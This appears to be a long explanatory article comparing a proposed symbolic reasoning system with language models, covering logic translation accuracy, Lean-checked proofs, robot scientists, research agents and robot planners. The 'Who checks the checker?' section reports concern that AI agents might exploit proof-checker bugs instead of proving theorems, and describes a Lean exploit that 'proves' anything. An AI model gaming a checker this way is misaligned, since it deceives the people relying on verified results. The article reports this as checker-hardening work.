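Lenat and Marcus published their paper a month before Lenat died. They argue that language models learn to be plausible rather than correct. They compare the models to Kahneman's System 1 and Cyc to System 2, and Graepel later made the same comparison with AlphaGo in place of Cyc. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including giving sources for each step, revising beliefs when new information arrives and knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

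They don't think Cyc can meet this standard alone, because it contains too little knowledge and is too poor at conversation. They propose that Cyc check a language model's output, draw further conclusions from it and give explanations that people can audit. The language model would translate text into CycL, so people would have much less CycL to write themselves.

Lenat and Marcus's main evidence on translation was discouraging. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to translate an English question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation impressed Cyc's team at first, but it left out "you" and made the date the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus still hoped Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English from scratch.

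In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a very different conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that researchers build their own knowledge into programs because it helps in the short term, but computing keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually win by a large margin. For example, he recalls that the chess programs that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

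Cyc fits this pattern well. Its growth depended on skilled labour, while language models acquired much broader knowledge by training automatically on text. But Sutton's argument is about performance, and the method that performs best may not leave a trace that anyone can audit.

Sutton's lesson is not an argument against every explicit record either. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that the general methods Sutton favours are search and learning. AlphaGo's search tree was an explicit record that a program built for itself, and it grew with the available computing power. The lesson is a warning to Metis only to the extent that people have to write the entries, choose the vocabulary or devise the reasoning rules.

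### Can language models write the entries?

Language models have become much better at this since GPT-3. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately three models translate English into first-order logic. This logic has "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", but it can express less than CycL. FOLIO and MALLS are standard collections of English text paired with formulas.

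The researchers first had to correct the datasets' reference formulas. Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 sentences from MALLS, and found mistakes in about 42% of the formulas in each. One MALLS sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula meant the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes them.

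The researchers then gave each model the text and a list of logical symbols with their meanings. A program checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the corrected one. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, did best of the three. It translated 86% of the MALLS sentences correctly, including 46 of the 49 (93.9%) that had only one reasonable reading. It scored lower on FOLIO, at 74.2%, partly because some items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one mistake makes the whole item wrong.

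Experts wrote FOLIO's original formulas, but only 57.5% of those items were right. Gemma had the advantage of a corrected vocabulary, but the comparison suggests that writing a record by hand doesn't make it accurate either.

The table shows what the MALLS results imply for a record of a million claims if errors are independent. It also includes a much better translator for comparison. The last two columns give the chance that a conclusion rests only on correctly translated claims.

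| Translation accuracy | Wrong entries in a million | Conclusion from 10 claims | Conclusion from 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (all MALLS sentences) | 140,000 | 22% | Almost 0% |
| 93.9% (one reasonable reading) | 61,000 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long, so a record that supported arguments of that length would need a translator at least as good as the one in the last row. Translation errors add to any doubt about whether the original sentences were true.

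The figure of 61,000 is very uncertain because it is based on three errors in 49 sentences. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which would mean 13,000 to 170,000 wrong entries. The three models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes.

On the other hand, the test didn't require the models to choose a vocabulary. In their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) show why this matters with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A model could treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or define a single property, "passed some exam". Both are correct, but the second can't record which exam a student passed. They found no work that directly evaluates vocabulary quality.

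In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) examined 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and a smaller model and judged 29 of them wrong, 14 because of vocabulary mismatches. In a large record, entries that use different names for the same thing can't be combined in a deduction, and contradictions between them go unnoticed. Cyc's staff prevented much of this by making each new assertion fit a shared vocabulary.

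Software can catch many translation errors. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) used a hand-built English grammar to work out what a sentence could mean, and accepted a language model's formula only if it matched one of those meanings. When a reasoning program used only accepted formulas, every answer it gave was correct. But it could answer only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the test, because one unconfirmed sentence was enough to block a question. The translations came from small models, so better models might allow the program to answer more questions.

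People can check the rest more efficiently if a model first flags the doubtful items. In a simulation by Brunello and colleagues, a perfect reviewer who started with the items Gemma had flagged had to check only about 5% of the MALLS sample to make 90% of it correct. Reaching the same accuracy by checking the original formulas in random order meant checking 76% of them. At the 5% rate, a million claims would require 50,000 checks, or a little over three person-years at Cyc's eight minutes each, and 100,000 entries would still be wrong.

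Translation therefore takes much less effort than it did for Cyc, but a person or another part of the system still has to establish whether each claim is true and in which context. Even a perfect translation of a false sentence is false, and a formula for "this drug is safe" may leave out that the trial included only adults.

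## Computer-checked mathematics: language models with an outside judge

Mathematicians accept a claim once someone has derived it from agreed axioms. A computer can check every step of the derivation, so a program can often settle whether the claim is true. This means a language model can suggest a proof and a separate program can check it. This is the closest working example of the separate judge that Metis proposes.

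### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, whose users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's website gives this statement as an example, here with p for the prime:

∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n

In words, every whole number n greater than 1 has a prime factor p. The proof has two cases. If n is prime, it divides itself. If not, some smaller number k greater than 1 divides n. By the same theorem, k has a prime factor p, and since p divides k and k divides n, p divides n.

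Lean requires a reason for each step. The last step uses a Mathlib theorem that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. Lean substitutes p, k and n for a, b and c, checks that the proof has already established both conditions, and compares the result with what the author wrote. If the author had written that n divides p, Lean would reject the proof. It would also reject the use of "the same theorem" as circular unless the author showed that k is smaller than n, since the proof could otherwise keep referring back to itself forever.

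A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this checking. The rest of the program includes tools that search for proofs, and these can be complicated or even faulty because the kernel checks whatever they find. It checks a language model's proof in the same way. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication, whoever suggested it. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory "only [the proof's] existence matters".

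### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaGo's method to Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, according to Lean's timeline. They treat proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position consists of what remains to be proved and what the program may assume. Each move is a step in Lean, and the program wins when nothing remains to prove.

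One neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search uses both to choose what to try. Some moves split the goal into several, like the two cases in the prime-factor proof. The program has to prove all of them, so the search values such a move by its hardest case.

The researchers first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For more practice material, they had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting problems, whereas the same mistake in a knowledge record would be a false entry.

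For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 points out of 42 was worth a silver medal, one point short of gold.

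Contestants have nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single one. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations of each, trained on them, and then returned to the original. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal scores within the contest's time limit, writing their answers in ordinary prose.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took a year to close. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project to write a proof in Lean, with £1 million in funding for five years.

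Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of agents running a general-purpose Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal.

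The agents failed at first because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores every statement in a shared graph, with links to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can look up which statements still need a proof and choose one. The graph is a knowledge record of the kind Metis describes, at least for claims that are either proved or not.

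An ordinary database could also serve as the record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me, in which 1,000 agents used one to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first run's. Anthropic had given them a head start, with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first run.

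Buzzard compiled the original proof himself and confirmed that it was sound. In his post *FLT* (2026) on the blog Xena, he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the compiled proof, since he was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof. He was impressed that AI could now convert thousands of pages of difficult mathematics into a form a computer can check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

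The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean.

This proof contains new mathematics, and Alpöge contributed much more to it than anyone did to the Fermat run. He worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

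Within a day, volunteers had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

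Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of another proof of the hypothesis, written by hand for human readers, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models were reporting problems in it. Someone had to find those problems and argue about whether they were fatal, whereas Alpöge's proof either passed or failed Lean's checks.

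### Who checks the checker?

The judge is also a program and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, including in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an exploit in Lean. The compiled version of one of Lean's text functions could return the whole original text when, by definition, it should have returned an empty one. A user could therefore "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, and the exploit worked only if the user let compiled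 code check part of the proof. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed this as an extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

Lean's developers also wanted a checker that they could prove correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked a proof that, if ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. A compiler could still introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and to prove that the translation followed the same method. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

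So a language model wrote part of the checker as well, and people can trust the result because another program checked it. Checkers written by different programmers are also less likely to share a mistake than a language model is to repeat its own when it checks its reading of a document.

### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program is free of certain faults. Programmers normally look for crashes by running a program on many inputs, often random ones, which is called fuzzing. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing can cover only a tiny share of them, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

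Until recently, such proofs were too much work for most software. Langley cites the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

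OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, describes how software turned each existing fuzzing test into a formal statement that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then used the Rocq proof assistant to prove the statement for the compiled program. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

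These proofs rule out crashes from memory errors when the test program runs on one type of chip. They don't show that a library gives the right answers, because a program can return wrong answers without crashing. To prove that a program is right, somebody has to state what it should do. In one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the format's published specification.

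### What the proofs mean for Metis

Metis is right that a separate judge can make conclusions trustworthy. Claude made mistakes during the Fermat run. One agent based a planned step on a false claim about certain functions until another agent pointed out the error, and the agents caught several other false statements before trying to prove them. But no error could get into the finished proof, because Lean accepted only complete arguments. The proof's correctness also didn't depend on whether Claude's chain of thought was faithful.

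A proof checker also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. The checker can identify the valid proofs automatically. Otherwise, the user would have to find about five valid proofs among 495 failed attempts that may look just as convincing.

Even if each of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be almost no chance that all of them were right. Lean can support arguments this long because it checks proofs instead of estimating probabilities. Metis's judge would have to weigh uncertain evidence, so its chains of reasoning would have to be much shorter, or be checked repeatedly against new evidence.

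The proofs are harder to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot reason. The agents in the Fermat run had a published proof to follow, but they had to supply the many steps it left out. In the Riemann proof, Claude contributed at least one of the key ideas. These results did not require replacing the language model with a different architecture. Graepel could reply that Lean is an outside aid, like the pen and paper in his answer to Duvenaud, but several laboratories have already connected their models to it.

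The results also show that people may be able to check an argument they cannot understand. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line per second would take 197 days without sleep. He released no paper to explain it, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Metis promises reasoning that people can audit, but a complete record this long would not be enough. A doctor who wants to know why a system recommends a treatment needs a short explanation as well as a guarantee that each step is valid.

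### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also on Xena:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An author would discover the mistake when trying to prove the statement.

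Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose the author requires a, b and c to be positive but accidentally adds that c is smaller than a. The statement is then trivially true, because aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader might believe that the proof settled Fermat's problem.

Mathematicians avoided this problem with the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof. Other mathematicians had time to examine the statement, and nobody could adjust it to fit the proof.

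Newer subjects have no such statement ready. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

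Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, so the risk is that readers will see the words "checked in Lean" and assume that the check covers everything.

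Programmers face the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes describing what a program should do and under which assumptions. Their company sells this service, but the fuzzing proofs support their argument. Claude could prove that 123 libraries don't crash because existing tests already defined what to prove, but no such tests define what a hospital's scheduling program should do for patients.

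### Where there is no checker

Most questions in medicine, law and engineering have no equivalent of Lean, because their answers don't follow from axioms. Suppose a guideline sets a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, up to a maximum of 500 milligrams, and a patient weighs 60 kilograms. A program can prove that the guideline allows 500 milligrams and not 600, but it can't prove that the patient weighs 60 kilograms, that the guideline applies to someone with damaged kidneys, or that the drug works.

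Still, many practical questions depend on fixed rules, and companies are trying to sell ways to check the answers. Amazon Web Services, where de Moura works, offers "Automated Reasoning checks" for language models' answers. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy, and a language model translates it into logical rules, which the customer can review. When a chatbot later answers a passenger's question, the service translates the question and answer too, and a logic program checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

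Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. The logical check is as strict as Lean's, but the service depends on language models to translate everything correctly, which even experts often failed to do in the FOLIO dataset. If the translation drops the airline policy's exception for cancelled flights, the service can prove that a passenger is owed nothing when the policy promises a refund.

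## Laboratory science and robotics: reasoning from noisy evidence

Metis aims first at science and robotics, where no program can certify that an answer is right. The evidence comes from instruments, cameras and published papers, all of which can be wrong. Researchers have already built systems for these fields that use explicit hypotheses, record the evidence and calculate which experiment to run next. One of the earliest was running by 2004.

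### The Robot Scientist

Ross King and his colleagues at the University of Wales built the Robot Scientist, a laboratory robot that chose its own experiments to work out what certain genes in baker's yeast do. Many of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes contain the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction. Biologists can obtain strains that each lack one gene. If yeast needs the missing enzyme to make a vital substance, the strain won't grow until somebody adds that substance to its growth medium.

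King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, explain that they limited the robot to about ten reactions, which yeast uses to make three amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They wrote these reactions down in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The system then worked in a loop:

1. The program listed hypotheses about the missing gene, each pairing it with one reaction.
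2. For each hypothesis, it deduced which media the strain could grow on. It predicted growth if it could find a route from the substances in the medium to all three amino acids.
3. It chose an experiment that would help to separate the hypotheses at a low expected cost.
4. The robot mixed yeast and medium in small wells, and an instrument measured whether the yeast grew.
5. The program ruled out the hypotheses that had predicted the wrong result, then chose the next experiment.

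For example, yeast turns a substance called chorismate into prephenate to make two of the amino acids, and into anthranilate to make the third. A strain that doesn't grow might lack the enzyme for either step. Adding anthranilate to the medium should restore growth if the strain can't make anthranilate, but not if it can't make prephenate, so the experiment can distinguish between the two hypotheses.

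A cheap experiment may reveal very little, so the program estimated the cost of the whole investigation:

expected cost ≈ price of this test + average price of the other tests × expected number of tests still needed

It calculated the last number by allowing one test for each bit of uncertainty that would remain, rounded up. Suppose eight functions are equally likely. A £5 test splits them into two groups of four, so two more tests are needed. A £1 test can only confirm or rule out one function. There is a seven in eight chance that it leaves seven functions, which need three more tests, so the average is about 2.6 more tests. If the later tests cost £10 each on average, the expected total is £25 starting with the £5 test and £27.25 starting with the £1 test, so the £5 test is better. If they cost £5 each, the totals are £15 and about £14, so the £1 test is better.

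Over five rounds of real experiments, the robot's accuracy rose significantly faster with this strategy than when it chose experiments at random or always took the cheapest. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the original paper in *Nature*, reports that choosing the cheapest experiment cost three times as much as this strategy, and choosing at random cost a hundred times as much. King and colleagues also report that the robot did as well as the best human scientists who tried the task.

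It managed this with poor measurements. The growth readings had about 25% noise, mainly because the equipment wasn't sterile and the plates contaminated one another. If that means one reading in four was wrong, a test that should have yielded 1 bit of information yielded only 0.19. The majority of five independent readings would still be wrong about 10% of the time, and contamination can spoil several readings at once. The cost formula doesn't account for such errors, so a single false reading could rule out the correct hypothesis unless the team caught it with control experiments.

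### Adam's discoveries and limits

The first robot only rediscovered known biology, and a technician still had to carry out some steps. Its fully automated successor, Adam, looked for new biology. Biologists believed yeast contained certain enzymes but didn't know which genes made them. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 of these enzymes and found statistical support for 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. For one enzyme, the researchers purified the proteins from three genes Adam had suggested and confirmed by hand that all three proteins acted as that enzyme.

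Adam also kept the kind of record that Metis wants. A tree of more than 10,000 pieces of research, ten levels deep, connects each of Adam's 6.6 million measurements to the experiment that produced it.

Even so, one well-supported conclusion may be wrong. Adam linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase. Removing the gene changed the yeast's growth, and the odds of seeing such a difference by chance were below 1 in 10,000. But biologists already knew that BCY1 helps regulate another protein, and that role could explain the change by itself. The statistics showed that the gene affected growth but not how it did so. Like the corroded cable in the pump example, the better explanation was missing from the list of hypotheses.

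The researchers also found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated these questions as open because its database did not include the published answers. Those answers agreed with Adam's, which made them a useful check on its method, but they also show that a system can be wrong about which questions are still open.

Adam's research was narrow because people had defined in advance what it could study and how. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions. Every hypothesis took the form "this gene makes that enzyme", so Adam couldn't propose that yeast made a substance by an unknown route. It tested its hypotheses only by growing yeast.

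Expanding the model was also hard. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, the purely logical method of generating hypotheses had worked for ten reactions but was too inefficient for all of yeast metabolism. The team replaced it with standard software for analysing genes and proteins. A question outside yeast metabolism would have needed another model, another source of hypotheses and probably other equipment.

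### Research agents and the claims that fail

Language models can now supply much of what people had to write for Adam. They can read papers, suggest hypotheses of any form and write programs to analyse data. The research organisation FutureHouse used them in Robin, which alternated between searching the literature and analysing data, mainly to find new treatments. Kosmos, which some of the same researchers then built at the company Edison Scientific, works across more fields.

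Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) is an AI system that takes a dataset and a goal from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that read papers or analyse the data. It adds summaries of their results to a shared store, which it uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its final reports cites a paper or the code that produced it. The store resembles Metis's knowledge record, although in Kosmos, language models write the entries and propose the next steps.

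The developers measured accuracy by asking expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists counted a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
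| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations failed most often, though with only 19 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. They are also the statements a scientist most wants from such a system, because they explain what the results mean.

The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept its arguments from influencing them, but the test measured only whether the statements were true, so a true statement with an irrelevant citation would have passed. The developers also selected the three reports, which they call representative.

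In one of the successful runs, Kosmos went further than its data allowed. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice from an experiment in which cooling protected the brain from injury, and concluded that the cold cells were recycling nucleotides, small molecules that cells use to store energy and build DNA. The original researchers had reached the same conclusion and calculated almost identical changes in the main chemicals. But Kosmos also ruled out that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data couldn't settle this because they recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it or using it up.

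An auditor could follow the citation to the code, run it again and get the same numbers. The mistake was treating those numbers as an answer to a question about rates. Metis's judge would have to recognise that kind of mistake, which requires knowledge of biochemistry as well as a record of the evidence.

### What "PhD-level" has to mean now

Graepel's claim that the prototype can reason about PhD-level scientific problems would have been remarkable a few years ago. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. The answers were unpublished and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5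 got 46 right, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and the best model with downloadable weights got 27.

These problems required more than looking up a formula. One problem called for adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, then solving the resulting equations numerically. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Contributors sometimes used AI to prepare their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers leaked into training data.

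If Metis's prototype answered all 50 questions correctly, it would beat an ordinary language model with tools by one answer. That difference could easily be luck, especially as each model took the full test only once. Metis therefore needs to show an advantage that the number of correct answers doesn't measure.

Unwarranted certainty may be one weakness. Without web search, Astra got 46 problems right, but in two of its four errors it rejected solvable problems as impossible. A physicist who trusted that verdict would abandon a good idea. If the system instead reported a 60% chance that the problem was impossible, the physicist would have a reason to keep trying.

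Metis's certainties would have to separate strong claims from weak ones as well as being right on average. If Kosmos had attached a certainty of 79% to every statement in its three reports, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the figure wouldn't have helped anyone decide which statements to check. If a laboratory had time to check 19 of the 102 statements, picking them at random would uncover about four of the 21 errors on average, while checking the 19 interpretations would uncover eight. An ideal system would give its lowest certainties to the false statements, so all 19 checks would find errors.

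Measuring this takes many questions, including some that the system gets wrong. A system that is right 99% of the time could easily make one error in 50 questions, and so could one that is right 95% of the time. A test on which the best models make almost no mistakes can't show which of them is better at recognising its mistakes.

Checkable evidence could matter even more. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They graded only the final answers, but somebody has to go through the working to find out which side made the error. Such disputes will become more common as models overtake the people who set the questions, and a system whose steps an expert can quickly check will have an advantage over one that gives only the right answer.

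The test also starts after much of the research is done, because someone has already chosen the question and turned it into a definite calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard. They describe this as an impression, not a measurement. Graepel considers choosing the next question the most important part of reasoning, so his system would have the most room to improve on current agents here.

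### Is robotics a reasoning problem?

Graepel told Butcher that it is, but engineers disagree about how much explicit reasoning a robot needs. An end-to-end network learns from recordings of people operating robots to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A planner first builds a description of the scene, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a robot arm at a table. Their planner, also called TiPToP, starts from one pair of images. Neural networks estimate the distance to each surface, suggest ways to grip the objects and translate the instruction into a logical goal. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the goal is that one packet is on the left tray and another on the right. The planner lists possible sequences of actions and tests whether the arm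 can perform them without hitting anything. In one scene, a can blocked every grip on a packet, so the planner rejected the direct sequences and chose a longer one that moved the can first.

The end-to-end network, π0.5-DROID, had trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with this type of robot. TiPToP used no robot training data.

| Kind of task | TiPToP succeeded | π0.5-DROID succeeded |
|---|---|---|
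| Moving one object, nothing in the way | 22 of 40 (55%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Picking the right object out of clutter | 27 of 45 (60%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Interpreting an instruction such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 (65%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 (58%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

The network was slightly better at simple movements, and the planner was much better when the robot had to interpret an instruction or plan ahead. TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials in its developers' laboratory, against 9 for the network. Its lead was smaller in tests by a separate team at the University of Pennsylvania, some of whose members are co-authors. There it succeeded in 42 of 75 trials, against 27 for the network.

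These results support Graepel's statement, but TiPToP's failures complicate it. In another 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of the 55 failures to a part of the system. The gripper missed or dropped the object in 31 cases, and the system got an object's shape wrong in 13. The model that identifies objects and goals caused six failures, and in the other five, the planner didn't find a plan in time. Gripping and shape errors made up four fifths of the failures, so better planning alone wouldn't have prevented most of them.

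To save computation, TiPToP normally treats an object as if plastic film were stretched tightly around it, which fills in the inner curve of a banana. The planner then reasons correctly, but from the wrong shape. In simulation, TiPToP failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while the network succeeded nine times without any explicit description of the banana.

TiPToP also looks at the scene only once, so if an object slips, the arm carries on as if it were still holding the object. The network receives new images 15 times a second and can try again. A robot with a knowledge record would have the same problem as TiPToP unless it kept checking its entries against what was happening, because an entry such as "the gripper is holding the cup" can become false in a fraction of a second.

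Graepel could fairly reply that noticing a failed grip is part of reasoning. In future work, Shen and colleagues want to add something close to his proposal, a planner that represents its uncertainty about where objects are and can move the camera to look behind an obstacle before acting. Their failure analysis also supports his case for explicit knowledge, because they could tell which part to repair. The cause of a failure is much harder to find in a network that maps images directly to movements.

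Planners do especially well when a task has exact rules. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They compared end-to-end networks with a system that combined a symbolic planner and learned movements. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the combined system succeeded in 95% of attempts and the networks in 34%. On a harder version that neither had seen in training, the combined system succeeded in 78% of attempts and the networks in none. Training took 34 minutes for the combined system and more than a day and a half for the networks. But few household jobs have rules as clear as the puzzle's.

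End-to-end networks can also improve quickly with the right training. On MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household tasks, TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time and π0.5-DROID 13.6%. But a network trained on data from the benchmark's own simulator reached 60.1%. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised another network's success on a set of long simulated tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. End-to-end networks can therefore overcome their failures at tasks with several steps, at least where they can practise on similar tasks.

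General models can now do much of the planning as well. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a system in which a single vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with no robot training plans a robot's actions and checks their results. The system's average success rate rose to 83.3% when the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Most of the remaining errors came from misjudging where things were in the image or declaring a task finished too early. A separate judge might catch the premature declarations, but it would need its own evidence, such as a second camera view or a reading from a scale under the tray.

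## Ineffable Intelligence and other new labs: the money and the computing

Graepel is the second of AlphaGo's makers to launch a London company in 2026. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, announced in April that investors had put $1.1 billion into his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Both men think language models have a basic limit, but they disagree about what it is, and their plans require very different amounts of computing power.

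### A record seed round

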